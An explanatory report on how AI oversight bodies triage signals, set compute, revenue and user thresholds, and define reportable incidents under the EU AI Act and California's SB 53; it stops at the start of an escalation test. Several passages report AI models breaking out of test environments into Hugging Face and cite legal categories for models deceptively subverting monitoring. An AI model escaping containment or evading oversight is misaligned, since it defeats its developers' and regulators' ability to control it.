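# How regulators and AI safety institutes decide which AI developments warrant action

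## What triage means for an oversight body, and what counts as a miss

Governments monitor artificial intelligence through public oversight bodies. Some are regulators, which have legal powers to question, restrict or fine companies. Others are safety institutes, which test AI models and advise ministers but cannot give companies orders. Both receive signals, which are pieces of information suggesting that an AI development may need attention, such as a company's incident report, a complaint from the public, a test result or an expert's warning. Oversight bodies receive more signals than their staff can investigate, so they triage them, sorting them into those to act on now, those to watch and those to drop.

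Oversight bodies can have few staff for the amount of work they face. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Union's model evaluation unit had 36 people five days before the EU's enforcement powers over AI models took effect in August 2026. In 2015, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which polices defects in cars, had eight people screening roughly 330 complaints a day, or about 41 each, according to *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA’s Efforts* (2015), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General.

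### The kinds of oversight body

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, directly regulates the providers of general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build products. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Authorities in the member states are largely responsible for enforcement against high-risk uses of AI, but preparations there are late. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight countries had told the Commission which office would serve as their single point of contact.

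Sector regulators encounter AI in products and services they already oversee. NHTSA does so for cars, the US Food and Drug Administration for medical devices, Ofcom in Britain for online content, data-protection authorities for privacy, and central banks and securities regulators for finance. Many have stronger powers than any AI-specific body, and procedures that predate AI. NHTSA is useful for understanding triage in general because auditors have repeatedly reviewed its files and published their findings.

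Safety institutes have expertise but little power to compel anyone. Britain's AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation within a government department that exists to inform governments. It "is not a regulator", according to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), and it depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, which guarantees neither access to a model before release nor disclosure of incidents. This may change. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government tabled a clause that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems. The American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gets 10 million dollars a year, about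 an eighth of the British institute's budget. As of November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### From signal to action

Before an oversight body acts on a signal, the signal goes through intake, a relevance filter and ranking. Intake is the set of channels through which signals arrive. The AI Office opened three in August 2026: a complaint tool for the public, a confidential one for whistleblowers, and one for companies that build on someone else's model. The relevance filter is the rule or judgement the body uses to decide whether to consider a signal at all. The body then ranks the remaining signals, because it has only a few investigators to work on them.

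An oversight body is already doing triage when it decides how broad a range of reports to accept. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points to aviation, where NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the aviation regulator, and describes a tradeoff between the reliability of reports and the resources needed to process them. Relying on automatic detection would not remove the need to make this decision. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

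NHTSA's defects office works in five stages: data collection, data review, issue review, investigation and recall management. According to the Inspector General's audit, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), the agency received 75,267 consumer complaints in 2019, of which 32,482 raised issues needing further review. It opened 88 investigations that year but oversaw 966 recalls, because manufacturers often chose to recall a vehicle after talking to the agency and before any formal investigation. Counting only investigations would therefore badly understate the effects of the agency's triage.

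"Action" therefore ranges from requesting information, through testing a model and opening an investigation, to ordering a recall or imposing a fine. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026. A Commission spokesman told reporters in September 2026 that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A safety institute can only test models and give advice, which may or may not carry weight.

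### Misses, false alarms and what they cost

A filter can go wrong in two ways. A false negative, or miss, is a signal that warranted action but that the body dropped, excluded or never received. A false positive, or false alarm, is a signal that the body pursued but that did not warrant action. A filter's sensitivity is the share of signals warranting action that it lets through, and its specificity is the share of all other signals that it drops.

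Suppose 1,000 signals arrive and 20 of them warrant action. Here is what two filters would do with them:

| | Looser filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Specificity | 90% | 99% |
| Warranted action and pursued | 16 | 10 |
| Warranted action and dropped (misses) | 4 | 10 |
| False alarms | 98 | about 10 |
| All signals pursued | 114 | about 20 |
| All signals dropped | 886 | about 980 |

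The looser filter looks bad to the office's staff because about 86% of the files they open under it turn up nothing. Under the stricter filter, half the files turn up something, but the office misses six more problems and nobody there sees those misses. An agency that judges itself by how often its investigations succeed will tend to drift towards the stricter filter. There is some evidence of this at NHTSA, where the DOT Office of Inspector General found in 2015 that the defects office emphasized the issues most likely to result in a recall.

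Which filter is better depends on what each error costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a signal warrants action, $C_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a miss. Pursuing the signal has an expected cost of $(1-p) \times C_{FP}$, and dropping it has an expected cost of $p \times C_{FN}$. Pursuing is the cheaper choice whenever

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

The principle is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Elkan (2001) set it out for automatic classifiers in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) states it in this form. If a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, so an oversight body should pursue any signal with more than about a 2% chance of being real.

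Applied to the table, the rule favours the looser filter. If a false alarm counts as one unit and a miss as 50, the looser filter's errors total 298 units and the stricter filter's about 510. The totals would be equal if a miss counted about 15 times as much as a false alarm. If the looser filter passes everything that the stricter one does, it adds about 94 signals, of which 6 warrant action. That share, about 6%, is well above the 2% threshold.

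The rule also gives a different threshold for each kind of action. A letter asking a company for documents does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, so a small probability justifies it. A mistaken recall might do as much harm as it was meant to prevent, which would put the threshold at 50%. This is a decent argument for working in stages, as NHTSA does, starting with the steps that would be least harmful if mistaken.

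The rule works only under two conditions, and oversight bodies often meet neither. One is that the probabilities are calibrated. *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that the cost threshold requires estimates for which about 2% of the signals rated at 2% turn out to warrant action, so a score that only ranks signals is not enough. NHTSA was far from meeting this condition in 2015. According to the auditors, its defects office had never worked out what its statistical tests on manufacturers' data would show if there were no defects, so it could not tell a real trend from random variation.

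The other condition for using a sensitive filter is that the body can either work through everything it flags or rank it well. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) separates independent decisions from those that compete for a fixed number of places. A cost threshold suits independent decisions. But an office that can open only 50 files can't open all 114 that the looser filter flags. If it picks 50 of them at random, it will find about 7 of the signals that matter, whereas the stricter filter would have found 10 in only 20 files.

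### Why nobody knows how many misses there are

A false alarm leaves a record and usually annoys a company, but a miss is hard to tell apart from the other dropped signals. The looser filter drops 886 signals, 4 of which are misses. An auditor who rereads 100 of the dropped signals at random will find 0.45 misses on average and has a 62% chance of finding none. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would need to reread more than half of them.

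Rereading a report also works only if the reader recognises the significance of what it says. In June 2007 General Motors gave NHTSA a state trooper's report on a fatal crash. The report identified the ignition switch as a possible reason the air bags had not deployed. Two members of the defects office reviewed it that year, and neither noted the link. A second reviewer with the same training can easily make the same mistake.

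So people outside the agency bring most misses to light. The 2015 audit followed a Senate hearing, a request from the Secretary of Transportation and GM's recall of 8.7 million vehicles over that switch. An earlier audit, begun in 2010, responded partly to congressional concern about Toyota cars that accelerated unintentionally (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2016). Journalists and politicians have already drawn attention to possible misses in AI. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through it, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post.

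This route to discovery skews the record towards sudden harms that killed people and that investigators could trace to one product. It also skews the record towards agencies with an inspector general who can open their files, so NHTSA's long list of known failures is partly a result of its being well audited. A testing centre that publishes nothing will have few known misses, however much it overlooks. The record is worst at capturing standing conditions, which are continuing harms spread over many people with no single event to report. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem how to count incidents when the harm from one model is spread in this way.

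### The test for a documented miss

The true number of misses can't be known, so the usable evidence is the documented ones. A case qualifies if the public record establishes that a signal existed, that the oversight body did not or could not act on it, and that later harm or action showed the signal mattered. Signals picked up late also qualify if the delay is on record.

The GM ignition switch defect clearly counts as a miss. NHTSA received data on the defect as early as 2003, some of which described the problem specifically. In November 2007 its defects office considered a proposal to investigate the air bags and turned it down without recording why. The recalls began in February 2014, and by June 2015 GM's compensation fund had approved 114 death claims and 229 injury claims. The 2023 audit's finding that 41% of the office's issue records lacked a priority score does not count as a miss,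 because it does not link a dropped signal to a later harm. It is still worrying, since some of those records concerned fires and fuel leaks.

A documented miss may not be a mistake, because even a filter set exactly according to the cost rule drops some signals that turn out to matter. In hindsight, each of those signals looks obvious. Learning from a miss requires asking what would have prevented it, and it helps to distinguish three causes.

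- **A badly placed threshold.** The body, or the law, drew a line and the signal fell on the wrong side of it. Moving the line would have caught it.
- **Missing expertise.** The signal arrived and someone looked at it without seeing what it meant. NHTSA officials told the auditors that in 2007 they had been uncertain when the air bags were supposed to deploy.
- **Procedures made for something else.** The form or category had no proper place for the information, so neither a lower threshold nor a cleverer reader would have helped much. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a classification by technology drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's language models: it would now put most incidents under "other".

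Real cases mix these, and some failures fit none of them. After the 2007 decision, a senior NHTSA official asked for more information on the air bags. The screener who was monitoring the issue left in 2008, and the division chief never reassigned the task.

It also matters whether the body had the signal at all. NHTSA had the trooper's report and overlooked what was in it. By contrast, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. One of the law's categories is loss of control over a model, but only where it causes death or bodily injury. Better training for staff in the state office that receives the reports would not have helped, because nobody had to send one, and it is up to the legislature to fix that kind of miss.

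Between the two are cases in which a company withholds something it owes, or may owe. One car manufacturer left some 1,700 death and injury claims out of its reports to NHTSA. Agency staff had asked about inconsistencies in late 2011 or early 2012, but the agency took no enforcement action until the company admitted the omission in October 2014, so the agency is partly responsible for the miss. A less clear case comes from the EU. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. The AI Act requires reports of serious incidents but is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. Until that is settled, it is hard to say whether OpenAI broke the rule or the incident fell outside it.

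## Thresholds of computing power, revenue and users

SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in because of how the law defines an incident. Before that definition matters, a threshold determines whether a developer must report to the state at all. Legislators usually set the threshold as a number, such as the computing power used to develop a model, the developer's revenue or a service's number of users. A developer below the threshold does not have to report, so the oversight body has to learn about its models from complaints, the press or its own testing.

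The usual measure for AI models is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's threshold is $10^{25}$ operations. California's is ten times higher, at $10^{26}$, so a model can exceed the EU's threshold without reaching California's.

### How the EU classifies a model

The AI Act places extra duties on systemic-risk models, which are general-purpose models whose capabilities or reach could cause harm across the EU. The test in Article 51 is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to measure, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if it took more than $10^{25}$ operations to train.

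1. The developer adds up its compute. The Act's recitals count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as the main training run.
2. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so a notification can arrive before the model is finished.
3. The developer may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the class.
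4. The Commission may designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the Act's scientific panel.
5. The developer may ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, if it has new reasons.

Annex XIII of the Act lists the factors the Commission should weigh when it designates a model. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for California legislators, quotes a summary of the list. The factors include the model's number of parameters (its adjustable values), the size of the dataset, benchmark results, and the cost, time and energy of training. They also include the model's reach, for instance whether at least 10,000 registered business users have it.

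The power to designate is meant to cover capable models that took little compute to train. It works only if the AI Office notices the model, since developers below the compute threshold send no notification, and only if the office's small evaluation unit has staff free to examine it. The Act's coverage of capable models therefore depends partly on the office's staffing and expertise.

The Commission can also change the threshold itself through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object. The Act lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to change it. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act, which led to the 2026 amendment, left the threshold at $10^{25}$.

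### Where DeepSeek-V3 falls

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute with a simple formula:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

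DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

$$C \approx 6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

That is a third of the EU's line and about a thirtieth of California's.

The result depends heavily on which parameters are counted in $N$. V3 is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only a small part of the network. It has 671 billion parameters in total, and using that figure in the formula would give about $6 \times 10^{25}$, about six times the EU's threshold. The correct figure is the number of parameters active for each token, because the rest do no arithmetic for that token.

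DeepSeek's technical report gives about 2.66 million chip-hours for the main training run, which allows a rough check of the computing estimate. Spread over those chip-hours, the estimated total comes to about $3.4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per chip per second. That is roughly a third of the chip's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is believable for a large run.

DeepSeek built R1, the reasoning model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, by taking V3's base model and adding reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on practice tasks. To reach the EU's threshold, DeepSeek would have had to use about twice as much compute on that later training as on the original run, and to reach California's, about 29 times as much. The Assembly committee's analysis of a bill on frontier models named R1 as a modern example, although the bill's definition of "frontier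 model" almost certainly excludes it.

Italy's data-protection authority moved to block DeepSeek's chatbot at the end of January 2025, and Australia banned it from government devices days later. Both used privacy and security powers, which apply regardless of how much compute was used to train a model.

A $10^{25}$ threshold would not have flagged R1, one of the most discussed AI releases of that winter. The Annex XIII criteria might have, since R1 scored close to leading American models on benchmarks and its app spread very quickly. The case does not count as a documented miss, because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025 and no developer had to notify regulators before then.

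### California's two numbers

The $10^{26}$ figure first appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report large training runs to the federal government. The order set a much lower threshold, $10^{23}$, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because a small specialised model might be dangerous in that field. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

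California's first attempt, a 2024 bill called SB 1047, set its threshold at $10^{26}$ operations together with a training cost of over $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly objecting to the threshold. He wrote in his veto message, "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous." A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and no separate one for biology.

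The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes a finding that models that are behind the frontier or made by smaller companies may eventually pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be needed.

SB 53 has two tiers. A company that trains a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations is a "frontier developer" and must report critical safety incidents and publish a short transparency report. If the company and its affiliates also had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish a safety framework and summarize for the state its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally.

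The revenue test exempts start-ups from the heavier paperwork, along with any laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has very little revenue. Legislators had earlier set the threshold at $100 million and raised it in response to opponents of the bill, according to the Assembly committee.

New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, covered companies based on how much they had spent on compute. Legislators and Governor Kathy Hochul then agreed on a version that replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law. South Korea also set the threshold for its safety duties at $10^{26}$ operations, and uses revenue and user numbers to decide which foreign companies must appoint a local representative.

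| Law | Compute | Revenue | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ operations | None | 10,000 business users, as one criterion for designation |
| California SB 53 | $10^{26}$ operations | $500 million, for heavier duties | None |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | $10^{26}$ operations | $500 million | None |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | $10^{26}$ operations, for safety duties | 1 trillion won, for a local representative | 1 million a day, for a local representative |
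| EU Digital Services Act | None | None | 45 million a month in the EU |

Most governments have no such threshold, and many have not defined what it would measure. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Only 22% of the provisions it found are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions requires model developers to evaluate their models. Regulators there have to notice AI problems through their existing mandates.

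### What Kaplan's disclosure means for SB 53

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under $10^{26}$ operations. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. The explanation reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) is that algorithms have improved so fast that compute is no longer a good enough measure of what a model can do.

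SB 53 defines covered companies and covered models separately, so its wording does not seem to support the broad conclusion that the law no longer covers Anthropic.

A company is a frontier developer if it "has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model. One such model is enough, and the definition sets no time limit. Kaplan's figure applies only to "most" models, so some may be larger. Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's strongest models, sold as Mythos and Fable, used more. If Nesov is right about even one of them, Anthropic is a frontier developer, and its revenue puts it in the upper tier.

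Most of the duties, though, apply only to the company's *frontier models*:

- The safety framework has to address frontier models.
- The transparency report is due when the company deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model.
- Incident reports are compulsory for frontier models. For smaller models the law encourages them but does not require them.
- Whistleblower protection is broader. It covers employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who warn of catastrophic danger from any of the company's foundation models, whatever its size.

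So if Anthropic released a model that took $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train and was the most capable in the field, California could not require a transparency report or an incident report about it. Anthropic might still publish the information voluntarily.

This gap came from a late change to the bill. The Assembly committee lists "excluding foundation models that do not meet the compute threshold" among the amendments made in 2025 to address opposition concerns.

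The gap is somewhat smaller under the law's method of counting compute, which includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Kaplan's figure also includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that backslashN relayed, so it can be compared directly with the legal total.

A series of modest updates can bring a model under the law. Suppose a company trains a base model with $7 \times 10^{25}$ operations and releases a version after another $2 \times 10^{25}$ of reinforcement learning. At $9 \times 10^{25}$, that version is below the threshold. If the company builds its next version on top of that one with a further $2 \times 10^{25}$, the total reaches $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ and the new version is a frontier model.

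The count of training compute probably starts again when a company trains a new model from scratch, even if a larger model helped. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a larger model's outputs to pass on some of its abilities. SB 53 does not list the compute used to produce those outputs or to train the larger model, whereas the AI Act's recitals mention synthetic data. A Californian court might read "trained using" broadly enough to include this compute, but a developer near the threshold would have a good argument for leaving it out.

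If a start-up lightly fine-tunes a freely available model that took $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train, the result appears to be a frontier model, because the total includes the compute from the original run. But the start-up is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much compute. It hasn't, so it probably has no obligations to the state for the modified version.

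Kaplan's disclosure has less effect in Europe, where a Claude model avoids the EU's presumption only if it used less than $10^{25}$ operations. Some may have, since many used "considerably less" than $10^{26}$ according to the post, but a frontier model that used so little computing power would be surprising.

### Counting users

The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms and search engines, applies its strictest duties to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Services publish their own user counts every six months. The European Commission then designates those that reach this threshold, and the stricter duties begin four months after it notifies them.

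A service can cross the user threshold quickly. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 41.3 million EU users a month in the six months to March 2025, just under the threshold, and about 120.4 million in the six months to September. In late 2025 the Commission was still assessing whether to designate it.

The difficulty is partly that the Commission must decide how to classify ChatGPT before it can apply the threshold of 45 million users. The law was written for search engines that look through websites and for platforms that spread their users' posts. ChatGPT sometimes searches the web and sometimes answers from what it learned in training, often within one conversation. Changing the threshold would not settle how much of this counts as search, so this part of the difficulty comes from using a procedure built for an older technology.

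A user threshold suits harms that grow with the number of users, such as a popular service giving bad advice to teenagers. It does not cover a model that breaks out of a test environment before release, because that model has no users yet.

### Why legislators keep choosing compute

Compute has practical advantages as a threshold. Developers already track it because it is one of the largest costs of building a model. They can estimate the total before training starts, so an oversight body can prepare before anyone uses the model. Disputes over a number are also usually shorter than disputes over whether a model is "highly capable".

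Compute could also be expected to track capability. The Assembly committee wrote in 2025 that AI progress "owes mostly to" scaling, the use of more resources in training, so that the models needing the most compute were generally the most advanced. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who made one of the fullest cases for compute thresholds in 2024, recommended them as an initial filter for choosing models to examine more closely. They did not think compute alone should decide what a developer must do about a model's risks.

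The cost rule for triage supports using compute in that limited way. A frontier developer with under $500 million in revenue has to publish little more than a model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. If wrongly covering a model burdens its developer so little, the threshold for that duty should be low, yet California's is, oddly, ten times higher than the EU's. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that is a better reason to limit the more demanding duties.

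A fixed compute threshold also becomes less sensitive as training methods improve. Nesov guesses that methods that became available in 2026 let a developer reach the same result with about a third of the compute. If methods improved that much every year, a capability that took $10^{26}$ operations would take $10^{25}$ after about two years and one month. New models with that capability would fall below California's threshold almost at once, and below the EU's just over two years later.

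Outsiders are also worse at checking compute than supporters of thresholds had hoped. Nesov, an informed outsider, estimated that the Claude Opus 4 models took about $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations in their initial training, which put them above California's threshold of $10^{26}$. Nesov now thinks that several Opus models were below it. The $6ND$ formula works well when a developer publishes its parameter and token counts, as DeepSeek did. Otherwise, the state largely has to take the company's word or use legal powers to see its records.

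### Capability tests and rules for companies

Regulators could instead test what a model can do. Capabilities are closer to what legislators care about, and the AI Act's definition already depends on them. But a developer would learn whether the law covers a model only after training most of it, and the answer would depend on which tests the evaluators choose and how hard they try to draw out the model's abilities. An oversight body without skilled testers would rely on the developer's own results.

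Measurements taken partway through training do not solve this problem. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan replied with figures showing how much that measure leaves out. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than its o3 model but scored lower on the index, 137 against 149.

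The index scores came from different test set-ups, so small gaps may mean little, but the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is large. Kaplan also warned that limiting only pretraining could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which carries its own risks. Anthropic's proposal combines tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building its successor. Independent evaluators would work inside the laboratories. Both companies were discussing how to pace their own development, but a regulator choosing a threshold faces the same measurement problem.

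Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 that the rules should instead cover any company that spends above a set amount on AI research and development, and that regulators should look at everything such a company does. This would close the gap that Kaplan's disclosure exposed, because a covered company would have to report on all its powerful models, however little compute each one used. SB 53's whistleblower provisions already work roughly like this. A company rule would miss a newcomer that gets impressive results on a small budget, so it would still need something like the EU's power to designate individual models.

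California may go further. A state report released on 18 November 2026 recommends baseline safety standards for "all AI companies", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If legislators applied that literally, the state would have no size threshold, and its staff would need another way to choose among far more companies.

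SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust the scope directly, but under the final law only the legislature can. The department has to weigh how early developers can tell whether they are covered, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify it. The first two favour compute over capability tests. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page accepted public comments only until 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan published the figures most relevant to the question.

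## Incident-reporting rules: what developers must tell regulators

Once a developer is above the thresholds, the legal definition of an incident determines what it has to report. In most cases, the definitions in California and the EU require harm to have already occurred. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026, although New York's RAISE Act will require them from 2027.

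### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53's term for a reportable event is a critical safety incident. The California Legislature defined four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
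4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

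These large numbers apply only to catastrophes and deceptive models. Developers must report stolen weights or loss of control if even one person is injured. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that legislators added this injury condition in a late round of amendments.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, which limits its value as an early warning. If model weights are stolen, for example, the 24 hours can't start until someone has been injured.

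The report gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also file reports through the same confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. A large frontier developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Frontier developers with less revenue must also report, but the law sets no penalty for failing to do so.

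Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The public will get an anonymized annual summary. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

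A low number in that summary will be hard to interpret, because it could mean that little went wrong, that developers failed to report, or that most of what went wrong fell outside the definition. Mengesha and colleagues argue more generally that all raw incident counts mix together how readily people report, how widely they use AI and how often each use causes harm.

### The EU's definition and its two reporting duties

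Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of these:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

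This is much broader than California's definition. It covers indirect causes, and serious harm to property counts at well below $1 billion.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The 2026 amendment sends some of those reports to the AI Office instead, mainly where one company makes both the system and its underlying model (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

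Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably covers almost nothing yet. The rules that classify systems as high-risk start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery and toys. Until then, a provider can argue that it has no legally high-risk system to report on. Systems already on the market when the rules start will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

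The Act does not specify how many days developers of systemic-risk models have to report an incident. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that developers can follow to show compliance, sets specific deadlines. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) highlights the code's two-day deadline for reporting disruption of critical infrastructure and its 15-day deadline for reporting serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The code also gives developers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights, even if no one was injured.

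| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Death | 10 days |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with a systemic-risk model | "Without undue delay" |
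| Code of Practice | Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The Commission published a reporting template for systemic-risk models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Companies should be less reluctant to use the template because filing it is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out.

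But developers can't tell from a template whether an event is serious enough to report. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) offered definitions and worked examples, but only for high-risk systems. The draft itself (European Commission, 2025) expressly excluded reports under Article 55. Even the high-risk guidance, due in August 2025, was still not final by the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). In *GPAI Model Obligations in Force and Final GPAI Code of Practice*, the law firm Latham & Watkins thought the code left the criteria for reporting open too. The lack of clear criteria helps explain why it is hard to say whether OpenAI should have reported the RubyGems incident.

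The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, an exclusion relevant to the 2026 break-ins by AI agents during tests. But Article 55 requires developers to manage systemic risks that arise from development, so it is unclear how far the exclusion protects them. California's rules are somewhat clearer because its form includes a specific question about internal use.

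### Ten incidents and an eight-step test

Whether rules like these catch the right incidents is something that Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tried to find out. They designed a framework of their own for escalating incidents, choosing its criteria from 27 candidates in AI laws, incident databases and other industries' rules. An assessor applies the criteria in order:

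1. Was AI a causal factor, and how confident is the assessor?
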